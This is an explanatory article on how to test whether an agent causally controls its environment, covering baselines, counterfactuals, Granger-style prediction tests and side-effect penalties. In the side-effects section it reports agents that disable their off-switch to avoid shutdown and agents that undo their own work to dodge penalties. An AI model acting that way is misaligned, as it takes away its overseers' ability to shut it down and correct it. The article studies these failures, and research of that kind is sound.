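# How to measure whether an agent causally controls its environment: counterfactual, predictive and empowerment-based tests

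## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Measuring whether an agent causally controls its environment means separating the changes its actions cause from the changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a hand is just to the left of a box on a row of cells. At each step the hand goes left, stays or goes right, each with probability 1/3. Going right pushes the box one cell to the right, and the other two actions leave it where it is. A ball elsewhere on the row moves one cell with probability 1/2, whatever the hand does. An observer watching a single step may see the hand go right and both the box and the ball move. The problem is to determine which of these changes the hand controlled.

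Anyone who knows the rules can see immediately that the agent controls the box's movement but not the ball's. A learning robot starts without the rules. It has a record of what it did and what happened next, and the two movements look alike in that record. The difference matters for training. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) point out that early in training a robot arm rarely touches the object it should learn to move, so the few moments when it has any influence are the most useful to learn from.

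### States, actions and factors

Researchers usually describe such a world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward. The reward has no bearing on the question of control. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which the transition function assigns a probability distribution over next states to each pair of state and action. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions in each state. The hand's policy gives each action a probability of 1/3 in every state, so it has full support, meaning that every available action has a positive probability.

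The state here has separately described parts, called factors: the position of the hand, of the box and of the ball. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the state space as a product, S = S₁ × … × Sₙ, with one term for each factor. Let h, b and c be the cells of the hand, the box and the ball, let a be the action, and let a prime mark the next step. The transition then splits up:

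P(h′, b′, c′ | h, b, c, a) = P(h′ | h, a) · P(b′ | h, b, a) · P(c′ | c)

The action appears in the first two terms but not the third. The ball is an exogenous process, a part of the environment that changes independently of the agent's actions. The box's term contains h as well as a because the hand can push the box only when it is close. If the hand is two cells away, no action can move the box in this step.

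*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) describes a less simplified example, a network of machines with one variable for each machine. The network's layout determines which machines affect which. The machines' behaviour without intervention serves as the model of a "do nothing" action, or null action, with which the other actions can be compared.

The split into factors determines which questions about influence we can ask, and someone has to supply it. Seitzer and colleagues assume that it is known. If a designer had described the row only by, for instance, the sum of the box's and the ball's positions, the hand would have some influence on that sum, but we couldn't ask about the ball alone. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, complains that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on which variables to choose or which of an agent's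 policies should count as interventions. A robot's single motor command is formally an intervention, but seldom an interesting one. Both choices are easy in the example, which is one reason to use it.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Statistics alone describes how things vary together. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that no joint distribution of observed variables can tell anyone how that distribution would change if somebody interfered, and that every causal conclusion therefore rests on some causal assumption. His way of stating the assumptions is a set of structural equations, one for each mechanism. With the hand beside the box, they are:

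a = u₁

b′ = b + 1 if a = right, otherwise b

c′ = c + u₂

Here u₁ is a random draw from the three actions, and u₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention as an edit to this list. To compute the effect of do(a = right), we replace the first equation with "a = right" and leave the others unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome y in the edited model.

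The edit matters when the agent's choices depend on something that also affects the outcome. Suppose a lamp flashes just before the ball moves, and the hand's new policy is to go right after a flash and otherwise stay. In the record, the ball moves every time the hand goes right and never when it stays, so P(ball moves | right) = 1 and P(ball moves | stay) = 0. This could be mistaken for complete control of the ball. Under intervention, P(ball moves | do(right)) and P(ball moves | do(stay)) are both 1/2, because the edit cuts the link from the lamp to the hand and leaves the ball's equation unchanged. Under the original policy, the hand chooses at random, so observing and intervening give the same probabilities. Pearl derives this equality for cases where the background factors behind the action are independent of those behind the outcome.

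Interventions give an average effect, E(Y | do(x)) − E(Y | do(x′)), which is the difference between the mean outcomes under two actions. For the number of cells the box moves, comparing right with stay gives 1 − 0 = 1. For the ball, the same comparison gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Moving left rather than staying has no effect on the box. Holland (1986) emphasizes in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even when ordinary speech leaves the other one out. The outcome used for comparison, here the outcome of staying, is the baseline, and choosing it is a separate problem.

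An average effect describes what an action does in general. The question about the film was a counterfactual about one occasion, when the hand went right and the ball rolled: would the ball have stayed put if the hand had stayed still? *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) presents Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, with association at the lowest level, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. It gives "What if I had acted differently" as a typical counterfactual question.

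Structural equations let us answer this question in three steps. First, we infer the background factors from what happened. The ball moved, so u₂ = 1. Second, we replace the action's equation with a = stay. Third, we solve the equations again with the same u₂, which gives c′ = c + 1, so the ball would have rolled even if the agent had stayed.

That answer depends on the third equation being right, which experiments on the hand and the ball cannot establish. A rigged ball could also have a hidden coin, but move on heads when the hand goes right and on tails when the hand stays or goes left. Each action would still move the ball half the time, so the average effect would still be zero, and no number of randomised trials could distinguish the rigged ball from the original. Yet whenever the hand went right and the rigged ball moved, the ball would have stayed put had the hand stayed. The probability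 of necessity is the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. It is 0 for the original ball and 1 for the rigged one.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a similar case from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. On average, your choice of side makes no difference, but this time guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Pearl gives a medical version. If as many patients die with a treatment as without it, the treatment may do nothing, or it may kill some patients and save as many others. We can't tell which from the trial, because each patient can go through it only once.

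Holland called the obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If Yₜ(u) is the response of a unit u to a treatment t, and Y꜀(u) is its response to a control c, then the causal effect on that unit is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Nobody can observe both terms, because the unit cannot receive both t and c at the same moment. Holland saw two ways around this, both of which need untestable assumptions. One is to average over many units, which does not give the effect on any single unit. The other is to assume that the unit behaves the same way each time. Holland gives the example of a person who flicks a light switch and feels sure of what would have happened otherwise, but only if the light has not been going on and off by itself. Putting the box back for a second try seems harmless because the box resembles the steady light, but the ball resembles the flickering one. A simulator that can restore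 both the state and the random numbers gets closer than any laboratory to observing both responses, but it still needs a second run and a guarantee from its programmer that the two runs match.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that Pearl's separation of the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, is not justified. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) discusses this objection and notes a practical difference: computing the effect of an intervention from observations can require knowing only which variables affect which, whereas computing a counterfactual typically requires the full causal laws. The two balls support the separation, at least for measurement, because interventions give identical results for both balls while their counterfactuals are opposite.

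### Actual and potential control

Now let the hand stay where it is. The box does not move. Did the hand control the box in that step?

An agent has actual control of an outcome when the action it took changed that outcome. It has potential control when some available action would have changed the outcome, whether or not the agent took it. In the notation above, where Yₐ(u) is the outcome under action a, potential control requires only that two available actions give different values of Yₐ(u). Actual control requires that the value for the action taken differ from the value for the baseline. With staying as the baseline, the cases are as follows.

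| Situation | Does the box move? | Actual control of the box | Potential control of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand beside the box, goes right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand beside the box, stays | No | No | Yes |
| Hand two cells away, goes right | No | No | No |

The middle row is where the two come apart. Both properties are absent for the honest ball in every row.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from that middle row. In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) begin with a purely counterfactual criterion, under which an effect is controllable if some other action would have produced a different one. An agent next to a box then counts as controlling it even while doing nothing, which they regard as a defect. A learning system rewarded for this kind of control would receive the reward for almost every action in almost every state. They want a measure that credits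 the agent only when the box moves.

Seitzer and colleagues get the same result with a robot arm that moves away from a nearby object. Another action would have touched the object, so knowing where it ends up requires knowing the action. By their criterion, then, even moving away counts as a cause of the object's position. They accept this, and because the criterion does not distinguish individual actions that are causes from those that are not, they use it to identify the situations in which the agent has any influence. They call the agent "in control" in those situations.

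Actual and potential control are both valid things to measure. Someone assigning credit for a movement needs to measure actual control, while someone deciding where a robot should practise needs to measure potential control. Using a test for one as evidence of the other can lead to wrong conclusions.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

A yes-or-no answer is too coarse for many cases. A weak push might move the box only nine times in ten, and a gust of air from the hand might raise the ball's chance of rolling from 50 to 51 per cent. Several tests therefore measure dependence on a scale from information theory.

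Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. The unit is the bit with logarithms to base 2 and the nat with natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a lower entropy, 0.469 bits or 0.325 nats, because it is easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The ball's move is a fair coin toss, so its entropy is 1 bit.

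Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is 0.531 bits when P is the biased coin and Q is the fair one, and 0.737 bits when they are swapped. Because the order matters, divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is infinite when an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q, as when P is a fair coin and Q is a coin with two heads.

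Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It has two equivalent forms, and Seitzer and colleagues use both:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) D(P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y))

H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and a witness, who is right nine times in ten, calls out the result. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the call and 0.469 bits after it, so the call carries 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, of information about the coin. The second form gives the same number. Whichever side the witness names, the listener's probabilities go from 50:50 to 90:10, and the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.531 bits. The divergence cannot be infinite for the coin or the box, because P(Y) is the average of the distributions P(Y | x) and so gives some probability to every outcome that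 any of them allows.

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), so it does not show which variable affects which. Under the lamp policy, the hand's action and the ball's movement have one bit of mutual information, although the hand has no effect on the ball. Mutual information measures causal influence only when something outside the formula, such as random choice by the agent, guarantees that the actions do not depend on hidden causes of the outcome.

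An interaction is a particular moment at which one factor or the action affects another factor. Researchers have built several tests from these concepts, partly because interactions have no agreed statistical definition that is also practical for the learning tasks that Chuck and colleagues study. One kind of test compares what happened with a baseline, which may be the result of a null action or the normal outcome (what would usually happen). Another compares the predictions of a passive model, which is given no information about the suspected cause, with those of an active model, which is given that information. A third tests for dependence in one situation by holding the present state fixed and measuring causal action influence, the mutual information between the action and an object's next state. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry into its later observations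 or states, which is called channel capacity in information theory.

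## Comparing the outcome with a null action or a normal outcome

When the hand pushes the box, the simplest reason for saying that it controlled the movement is that the box would otherwise have stayed where it was. If the ball rolls at the same moment, the hand did not control the ball, because the ball would have rolled anyway. On this view, control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) traces the idea to Hume, who proposed that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. The comparison applies to a single occasion and leaves out whatever happens regardless of the agent, even if it coincides with the agent's actions. Anyone who could actually make this comparison would not be misled by the lamp that made the hand go right just before the ball rolled.

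Comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the action is difficult. An agent always does something, even if it only stays put, so removing one action means replacing it with another.

### Three baselines for a single step

Corcoll and colleagues start from the individual causal effect, which compares two versions of the same occasion:

Y(x) ≠ Y(x̃)

Here Y(x) is the outcome if X takes the value x, and Y(x̃) is the outcome if X takes some other value. For an agent, the outcome is the perceived effect e(a) = o′ − o, the change from one observation to the next under action a. The test compares each element of the observation separately, so an action can affect the part of the picture showing the box without affecting the part showing the ball.

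The formula does not specify which other value to use. One option is to allow any of them. This tests potential control, so the box counts as controllable at every step the hand is beside it, whether or not the box moves. Corcoll and colleagues reject this option for that reason.

A second answer is to compare each action with the null action, which is staying. Going right then scores 1 and the other two actions score 0, as most people would judge. This comparison causes problems when doing nothing has consequences. In an example from Corcoll and colleagues, an agent stands near a bomb and loses health if it stays or goes left, but escapes if it goes right. Staying has no effect by definition, and going left has none because it leads to the same loss. The lost health would therefore never count as the agent's effect, even though one step would have prevented it. *Disentangling Causal Effects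 for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Corcoll and Vicente, 2020) had already made this objection, using the example of an enemy walking towards an idle agent.

Their remedy is to compare with a normal outcome instead. In the 2021 version, the normal effect is the average over all available actions, and the controlled effect is what remains:

e꜀(a) = e(a) − E[e(ã)]

For the box, the normal effect is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The 2020 version used the mode, the most common outcome across the actions, which is 0 here. The four criteria give these results:

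| Action | Box moves | Would some other action differ? | Against the null action | Against the average | Against the most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | Yes | 1 | +2/3 | 1 |
| Stay | 0 | Yes | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | Yes | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

The score of −1/3 for staying is a problem because Corcoll and colleagues wanted to give an idle agent no credit, on the grounds that the box normally stays still. The formula instead treats the average outcome as normal, which here is a move of a third of a cell, so staying leaves the box a third of a cell short. The scores of all the actions must also add up to zero, so if going right gets a positive score, some other action must get a negative one. Ignoring negative scores would not help, because a box that the agent pushes to the left also gets a negative score. A cut-off between 1/3 and 2/3 would work in this example, but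 it would have to change with the number of actions.

The negative value makes sense as a comparison between an action and its alternatives. Reinforcement learning has long used such a comparison, the advantage function A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and V is the reward it can expect from that state under its usual policy. Corcoll and Vicente interpret the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the reward. A negative advantage is unproblematic because it means that the action is worse than the policy's average. But for the separate question of whether the agent moved the box, the mode is a better baseline than the mean.

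The bomb shows the same mismatch. Suppose the agent has five actions, two of which reduce its health by one unit. The average change is −2/5, so staying scores −3/5 and each escape scores +2/5. Corcoll and colleagues write that no change in health is normal in their example and that moving right gets credit only for the agent's change of position. This treats the most common outcome as normal, rather than the average. But if four of the five actions reduced health, losing health would be the most common outcome, and the comparison would again not attribute the loss to the idle agent.

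Both versions also depend on how a designer lists the actions. If the hand is given two extra actions that do exactly what "right" does, three of its five actions push the box. The average outcome rises to 3/5 and the most common outcome to 1. Moving right then scores 2/5 against the average and 0 against the most common outcome, while staying scores −3/5 and −1, although nothing about how the hand or the box behaves has changed.

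### Chance events in the two runs

So far each action has had one fixed effect, which fits the box, but the ball moves at random. Suppose an experimenter runs the example twice from the same position, once with the hand going right and once with it staying, and compares where the ball ends up. The ball moves with probability 1/2 in each run, so the probability that it moves in exactly one of them is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Anyone who applied the individual causal effect literally would therefore attribute a difference in the ball to the hand in half of all such comparisons.

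The error comes from giving each run its own coin toss. If both runs share the same value of u₂, the ball's hidden draw, the ball does the same thing in both and the difference is always zero. The causal models that Halpern and Hitchcock use keep this value the same, because an intervention doesn't change the "context", the setting of every factor that comes from outside the model. In practice, keeping it the same requires a simulator that can restore its random numbers as well as its state.

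Comparing averages avoids this problem, provided that both sides are averages. The ball's average movement is 1/2 whatever the hand does, so the difference is zero. If only the baseline is an average, and e(a) is the movement the agent observed on this occasion, the ball scores +1/2 when it rolls and −1/2 when it doesn't, so the hand seems to affect it at every step. Averaging both sides removes this error but can miss an effect on a single occasion. The rigged ball also scores zero, although each of its movements depends on what the hand did.

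### A network that learns the normal outcome

An agent in the middle of a task cannot go back and try every action from the same state. Corcoll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the Controlled Effect Network, to estimate normal and controlled effects from recorded experience. An encoder compresses the current observation into a short list of numbers, which then goes to two branches. The normal branch receives nothing else, while the controlled branch also receives the action. A decoder turns the output of each branch into a picture of predicted changes, êₙ and ê꜀, and the sum of the two pictures is the network's prediction of the change e that the agent will see. Training minimises

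L = MSE(ê꜀ + êₙ, e) + α · MSE(êₙ, e)

where MSE is the mean squared error and α is a weight, set to 0.01 in the main experiments.

The controlled branch has all the information and could make the whole prediction alone. If α were zero, nothing would settle how the two branches share the work, since the normal branch could output anything and the controlled branch would make up the rest. The second term removes that freedom, because it makes the normal branch predict the full change without knowing the action. Under squared error the best such prediction is the average. If the branch predicts m and the true average is μ, its expected error is

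E[(m − e)²] = (m − μ)² + Var(e)

which is smallest when m = μ. For the box, predicting 0 costs 1/3, predicting 1 costs 2/3, and predicting 1/3 costs only 2/9. The controlled branch then has to supply +2/3 for going right and −1/3 for the other two actions, exactly the scores in the table. For the ball, the normal branch predicts 1/2 and knowing the action does not improve on that, so the controlled branch learns to output zero. The network averages both sides of the comparison, and the ball's rolling does not mislead it.

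The network learns an average over the actions in its training data. If the hand went right nine times in ten, the network would learn that the box normally moves 9/10 of a cell. Going right would then score only 1/10, and staying would score −9/10. Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that the network needs varied data, ideally from a random policy. Mohamed, one of the network's developers, adds in the master's thesis *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (2021) that in practice the data come from a policy that has already learned something, which makes them less diverse.

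### Tests against models that predict the action

At the time, the usual way to find what an agent controls was to predict its action. An inverse model encodes two successive observations and predicts which action led from one to the other. Ideally, the features it needs for this prediction are the ones the action affects. The Attentive Dynamics Model, a 2019 method, predicts the action from separate patches of the image and uses attention to select a few of them for the final prediction. The selected patches are treated as controlled.

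Both kinds of model need only enough information to identify the action. In the running example, the hand's own movement fully identifies it, so representing the box as well does not lower the training loss. Representing the box in the controlled branch does lower the loss, because the normal branch cannot predict the push.

In their 2021 experiments, Corcoll and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 samples from a random policy in each of four environments. In Spiders, the agent shares a 6 × 6 grid with a spider that moves at random. In Clusters, it pushes coloured boxes towards matching blocks, and in Lights, it presses buttons that switch on lights some distance away. The fourth environment, Montezuma's Revenge, is an Atari game in which a skull moves independently of the agent.

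One test used the predicted controlled effects as a mask that hid the rest of the picture. A classifier then had to tell from the visible part whether, for instance, an object's coordinates had increased, decreased or stayed the same. With a good mask, the classifier should succeed for controlled objects and fail for the spider and the skull. Another test gave the classifier the internal features of either the controlled branch or an inverse model. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.

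| Environment and object | Controlled Effect Network, masks | Attentive Dynamics Model, masks | Controlled Effect Network, features | Inverse model, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders: agent | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Spiders: spider (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Clusters: agent | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Clusters: box | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Lights: agent | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
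| Lights: button | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lights: light | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: agent | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: skull (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The feature scores for the skull are high because the skull stands still only when the agent dies, and this can be inferred from the agent's position. Without those events, both scores fall to about 0.35.

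The network clearly did better with boxes, but the table does not fully support the explanation for why the other models fail. The attention model guessed the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time, yet it did badly even on the agent itself, which it should have found. Corcoll and colleagues suspect this is because its attention mechanism selects so few patches. The inverse model should have ignored the distant lights, but it scored 0.99 on them. The network's masks in Clusters varied widely, by ±0.41 for the agent and ±0.37 for the boxes, so some runs probably went wrong.

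The measured accuracy also depends on how the ground truth is defined. In the three grid worlds, Corcoll and colleagues listed the controllable objects in advance and marked any that changed. They had a better method for Montezuma's Revenge, where they could save the game, try every action from the same point and compare the results. They then took the mode as the normal outcome, although the network learns the mean. As training went on, the network began to mark a few pixels in frames where, according to the ground truth, the agent had controlled nothing. They attribute this problem to the metric, because a single wrong pixel in an empty frame lowers F1 from 1 to 0. The baseline may also contribute, because an average leaves a small residue wherever an action not taken would have changed the picture, just as it leaves −1/3 on the motionless box.

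Mohamed tested whether the network helps an agent to explore. He used the bonus from an earlier method, Never Give Up, which rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it has already seen in the episode. States were compared by the features of either the Controlled Effect Network or an inverse model. In a version of Clusters that gave no reward until all the boxes of one colour were in place, agents using the Controlled Effect Network scored about 5 and those using the inverse model scored about 1, over at least three runs each. The inverse model was predicting actions with about 90 per cent accuracy by then, so poor training does not explain the gap. On a task with one key and one door, the two did equally well. In an empty room, the agent with the inverse model kept to the walls. Mohamed argues that several actions have the same result there, so the inverse model uses most of its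 capacity to distinguish those situations, which makes them look more novel than they are.

These experiments are small, and a higher game score is indirect evidence of control. Corcoll and colleagues also point out that attributing a change in pixels to the agent does not establish that the agent controls the object those pixels depict. In 2025, Chuck and colleagues returned to the null comparison but removed an object rather than an action.

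### Baselines over many steps

With more than one step there is another choice to make, namely the moment from which the agent does nothing. Researchers on side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent makes while pursuing a goal, have worked on this more than anyone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

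r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In the running example, the ball moves five cells on average in ten steps, and this baseline would count all five as the hand's effect. An agent penalised for its effects would therefore have a reason to stop the ball if it could. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, the starting-state baseline led the agent to take the dish off the belt.

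The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The sushi would be eaten in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent is penalized at every step for as long as an old effect lasts. Suppose the hand pushes the box once and then stays still for nine steps, and let d be the number of cells between the box and its baseline position. After each of the ten steps d is 1, so the total penalty for a single push is 10β.

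Repeated penalties like this can make an agent undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another grid world, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty at every step that the vase stays intact. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the inaction baseline produced this behaviour.

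The stepwise inaction baseline avoids it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, from the state the agent has reached. The push now incurs a penalty of β only once. All eight penalties passed the vase test with this baseline.

A baseline that is reset at every step can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. An inaction rollout fixes this by using a model to predict what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty compares the two predicted futures, so it counts the vase that breaks only in the future where the agent put it on the belt.

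Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, work through a starker case of delay. Their method, attainable utility preservation, compares what the agent could still achieve after an action with what it could achieve after the null action ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each Qᵢ is the best total reward the agent could expect if it had a different goal i. Suppose the only such goal is to remain switched on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future reward. Waiting one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the paper's setting of γ = 0.996. The single-step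 comparison misses almost the whole effect because the value of waiting is calculated as if the agent would do its best to stay on after one idle step.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds in 2019. The full method, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, behaved as intended in all five. The version without rollouts disabled the off-switch, the version with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and the version with the starting-state baseline stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. The planning agents had perfect models of very small worlds, conditions that favor any method that depends on predicting what would have happened.

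Turner and colleagues wanted an agent never to be penalized for doing nothing. Corcoll and colleagues rejected the null action as a baseline because it excuses an agent that stands idle beside a bomb. A designer who fears what an agent might do wants it to have a safe default, but someone who wants to know which outcomes depended on the agent has no reason to exempt idleness. Even for safety, the default can fail, as Krakovna and colleagues show with the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Letting go of the controls at almost any moment would lead to a crash, so compared with that baseline, the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but see no general way to define one like it for every task.

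Later work has kept the null action and improved other parts of the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses a baseline action that someone has to designate, but it adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Two sufficient causes, and what counts as normal

All of these baselines fail in some cases. Suppose a gust of wind catches the box just as the hand pushes it. Either alone would have moved the box one cell, and together they also move it one cell. The hand did push the box, but going right scores 1 − 1 = 0 against both the null action and the average, because the wind moves the box one cell whatever the hand does.

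This is overdetermination, and Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case with a forest fire. In their model, L = 1 if lightning strikes, M = 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and FF = 1 if there is a fire. If either is enough to start the fire, then FF = max(L, M), so when both occur, removing one does not prevent the fire. In a related example they take from Wright, a woman drinks poisoned tea, but someone shoots her before the poison works. The shot killed her even though she would have died without it.

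The usual fix is to check for dependence under a contingency, meaning a change to some other part of the situation. If there had been no poison, the woman would have died with the shot and lived without it. If there had been no gust, going right would have scored 1 − 0 = 1. Allowing every contingency would go too far, because the poison would then also count as a cause of death, under the contingency that nobody fired. Definitions of actual causation therefore restrict the contingencies, though in different ways. The fix is demanding for a learning agent, which has to model the gust as a separate variable and know what the hand would have done to the box in still air.

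Dependence also fails to distinguish cases that people judge differently. While a homeowner is on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's neglect, and others disagree.

Halpern and Hitchcock respond by adding a ranking of possible worlds from more to less normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already stated the central rule that a test of whether B would have failed to happen without A should use only worlds more normal than the actual one. Causation can also come in degrees if each candidate cause is graded by the most normal world that reveals the dependence.

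The rule gives the answer for the hand that the average could not. If resting is normal for the hand, a hand that stays still causes nothing, because its influence on the box would show only in a world where it pushes, and that world is less normal than the actual one and so does not count. When the hand pushes, the world where it rests does count because it is more normal. Beside the bomb, inaction can be the less normal choice. If agents normally step away from bombs, an agent that stands still causes the loss of health.

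The rule is only as good as the ranking, and Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open what should determine the ranking. Two people who agree on every equation may still disagree about the cause because they rank the worlds differently. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that this makes actual causation partly subjective, though the causal model remains its objective core. Averaging over the available actions is also a choice of ranking, since it treats every action as equally normal, including those the agent would never take. Corcoll and colleagues call their own measure of normality "far from ideal" and think that an agent should learn from context what is normal.

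## Comparing predictions made with and without a cause

Comparing an outcome with a baseline requires deciding what counts as doing nothing, or as normal. Another family of tests compares predictions made with and without information about the possible cause. If the hand affects the box but not the ball, knowing what the hand is doing should help an observer predict the box's next position but not the ball's.

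The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test in 1969. To find out whether one series of measurements, x, helps to predict another, y, a statistician fits two models:

Passive: yₜ = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + noise

Active: yₜ = ψ₀ + Σ (ψᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + φᵢ xₜ₋ᵢ) + noise

The passive model predicts y using only y's own past, while the active model also uses the past of x. If the active model predicts y better by a statistically significant margin, x "Granger-causes" y. The term is unfortunate because the test shows only that x comes earlier and helps predict y, so econometricians call this "predictive causality".

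### Passive and active models

*Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023) adapted the test for learning agents. Its algorithm, Chain of Interaction Skills, trains an agent to control one object and then to use that object to control another. In Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against blocks, the chain runs from the agent's actions to the paddle to the ball. To build the chain, the algorithm has to detect which object affects which.

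Neural networks replace Granger's linear formulas, and each network outputs a probability distribution over the target's next state. One past step is enough, because the present state of a Markov decision process contains everything relevant to the next. The score for a pair of factors is the average gain in log-likelihood over a dataset:

Score = average of [log p_act(y′ | x, y) − log p_pas(y′ | y)]

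In the running example, the passive model receives only the box's position and learns that the box moves one time in three. The active model also receives the action and is always right. When the box moves, the gain is ln 1 − ln(1/3) = ln 3, or about 1.099 nats. When it does not move, the gain is ln 1 − ln(2/3) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405 nats. The average is

(1/3) ln 3 + (2/3) ln 1.5 ≈ 0.637 nats,

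which is also the mutual information between the action and the box's next position. For the ball, both models give each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the gain is always zero.

The average establishes that the hand affects the box in general, but not at which steps. The individual gains do not settle this either, since they are positive even when the hand rests. Chuck and colleagues therefore count a step as an interaction only if it passes two thresholds:

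log p_act(y′ | x, y) > ε_act and log p_pas(y′ | y) < ε_pas

A step qualifies if the active model predicted the outcome well and the passive model predicted it badly. Suppose the active log-likelihood must be above ε_act = −0.1 and the passive log-likelihood below ε_pas = −1. When the hand pushes the box, the active value is 0 and the passive value is −1.099, so the step qualifies. When the hand rests, the passive value is −0.405, which is too high. The ball never qualifies, because its active value is always −0.693, which is too low. With these settings the rule detects actual control.

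Chuck and colleagues illustrate the rule with three situations in Breakout. While the ball flies freely, both models predict it accurately, so there is no interaction. When the ball bounces off the paddle, the passive model predicts that it will carry on, but the active model, which has the paddle's position, predicts the bounce. This is an interaction between paddle and ball. When both models are wrong, something else must have happened, such as the ball hitting a block, which neither model has information about, or moving at random.

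Like the Controlled Effect Network, the passive model learns what usually happens in its data. If the hand moves right nine times in ten, a push has a passive log-likelihood of ln 0.9, or −0.105, while a step on which the box does not move has ln 0.1, or −2.303. With the same thresholds, the rule would flag the steps on which the hand rests and miss every push.

### Why rare contacts defeat the average

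Contact is rare in the tasks that Chuck and colleagues had in mind. A randomly moving paddle in Breakout hits the ball about once in 1,000 steps. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, its gripper touches the block about once in 1,500 steps.

Suppose the hand wanders along a much longer row and pushes the box only once in 1,000 steps. The passive model gives a movement of the box a probability of 1/1,000. The active model receives the hand's position and action, and still always predicts correctly. Its advantage is now ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on the step with the push, but only 0.001 nats on each of the other 999 steps, so the average advantage falls from 0.637 to 0.008 nats. The ordinary errors of a trained network could easily hide a difference that small.

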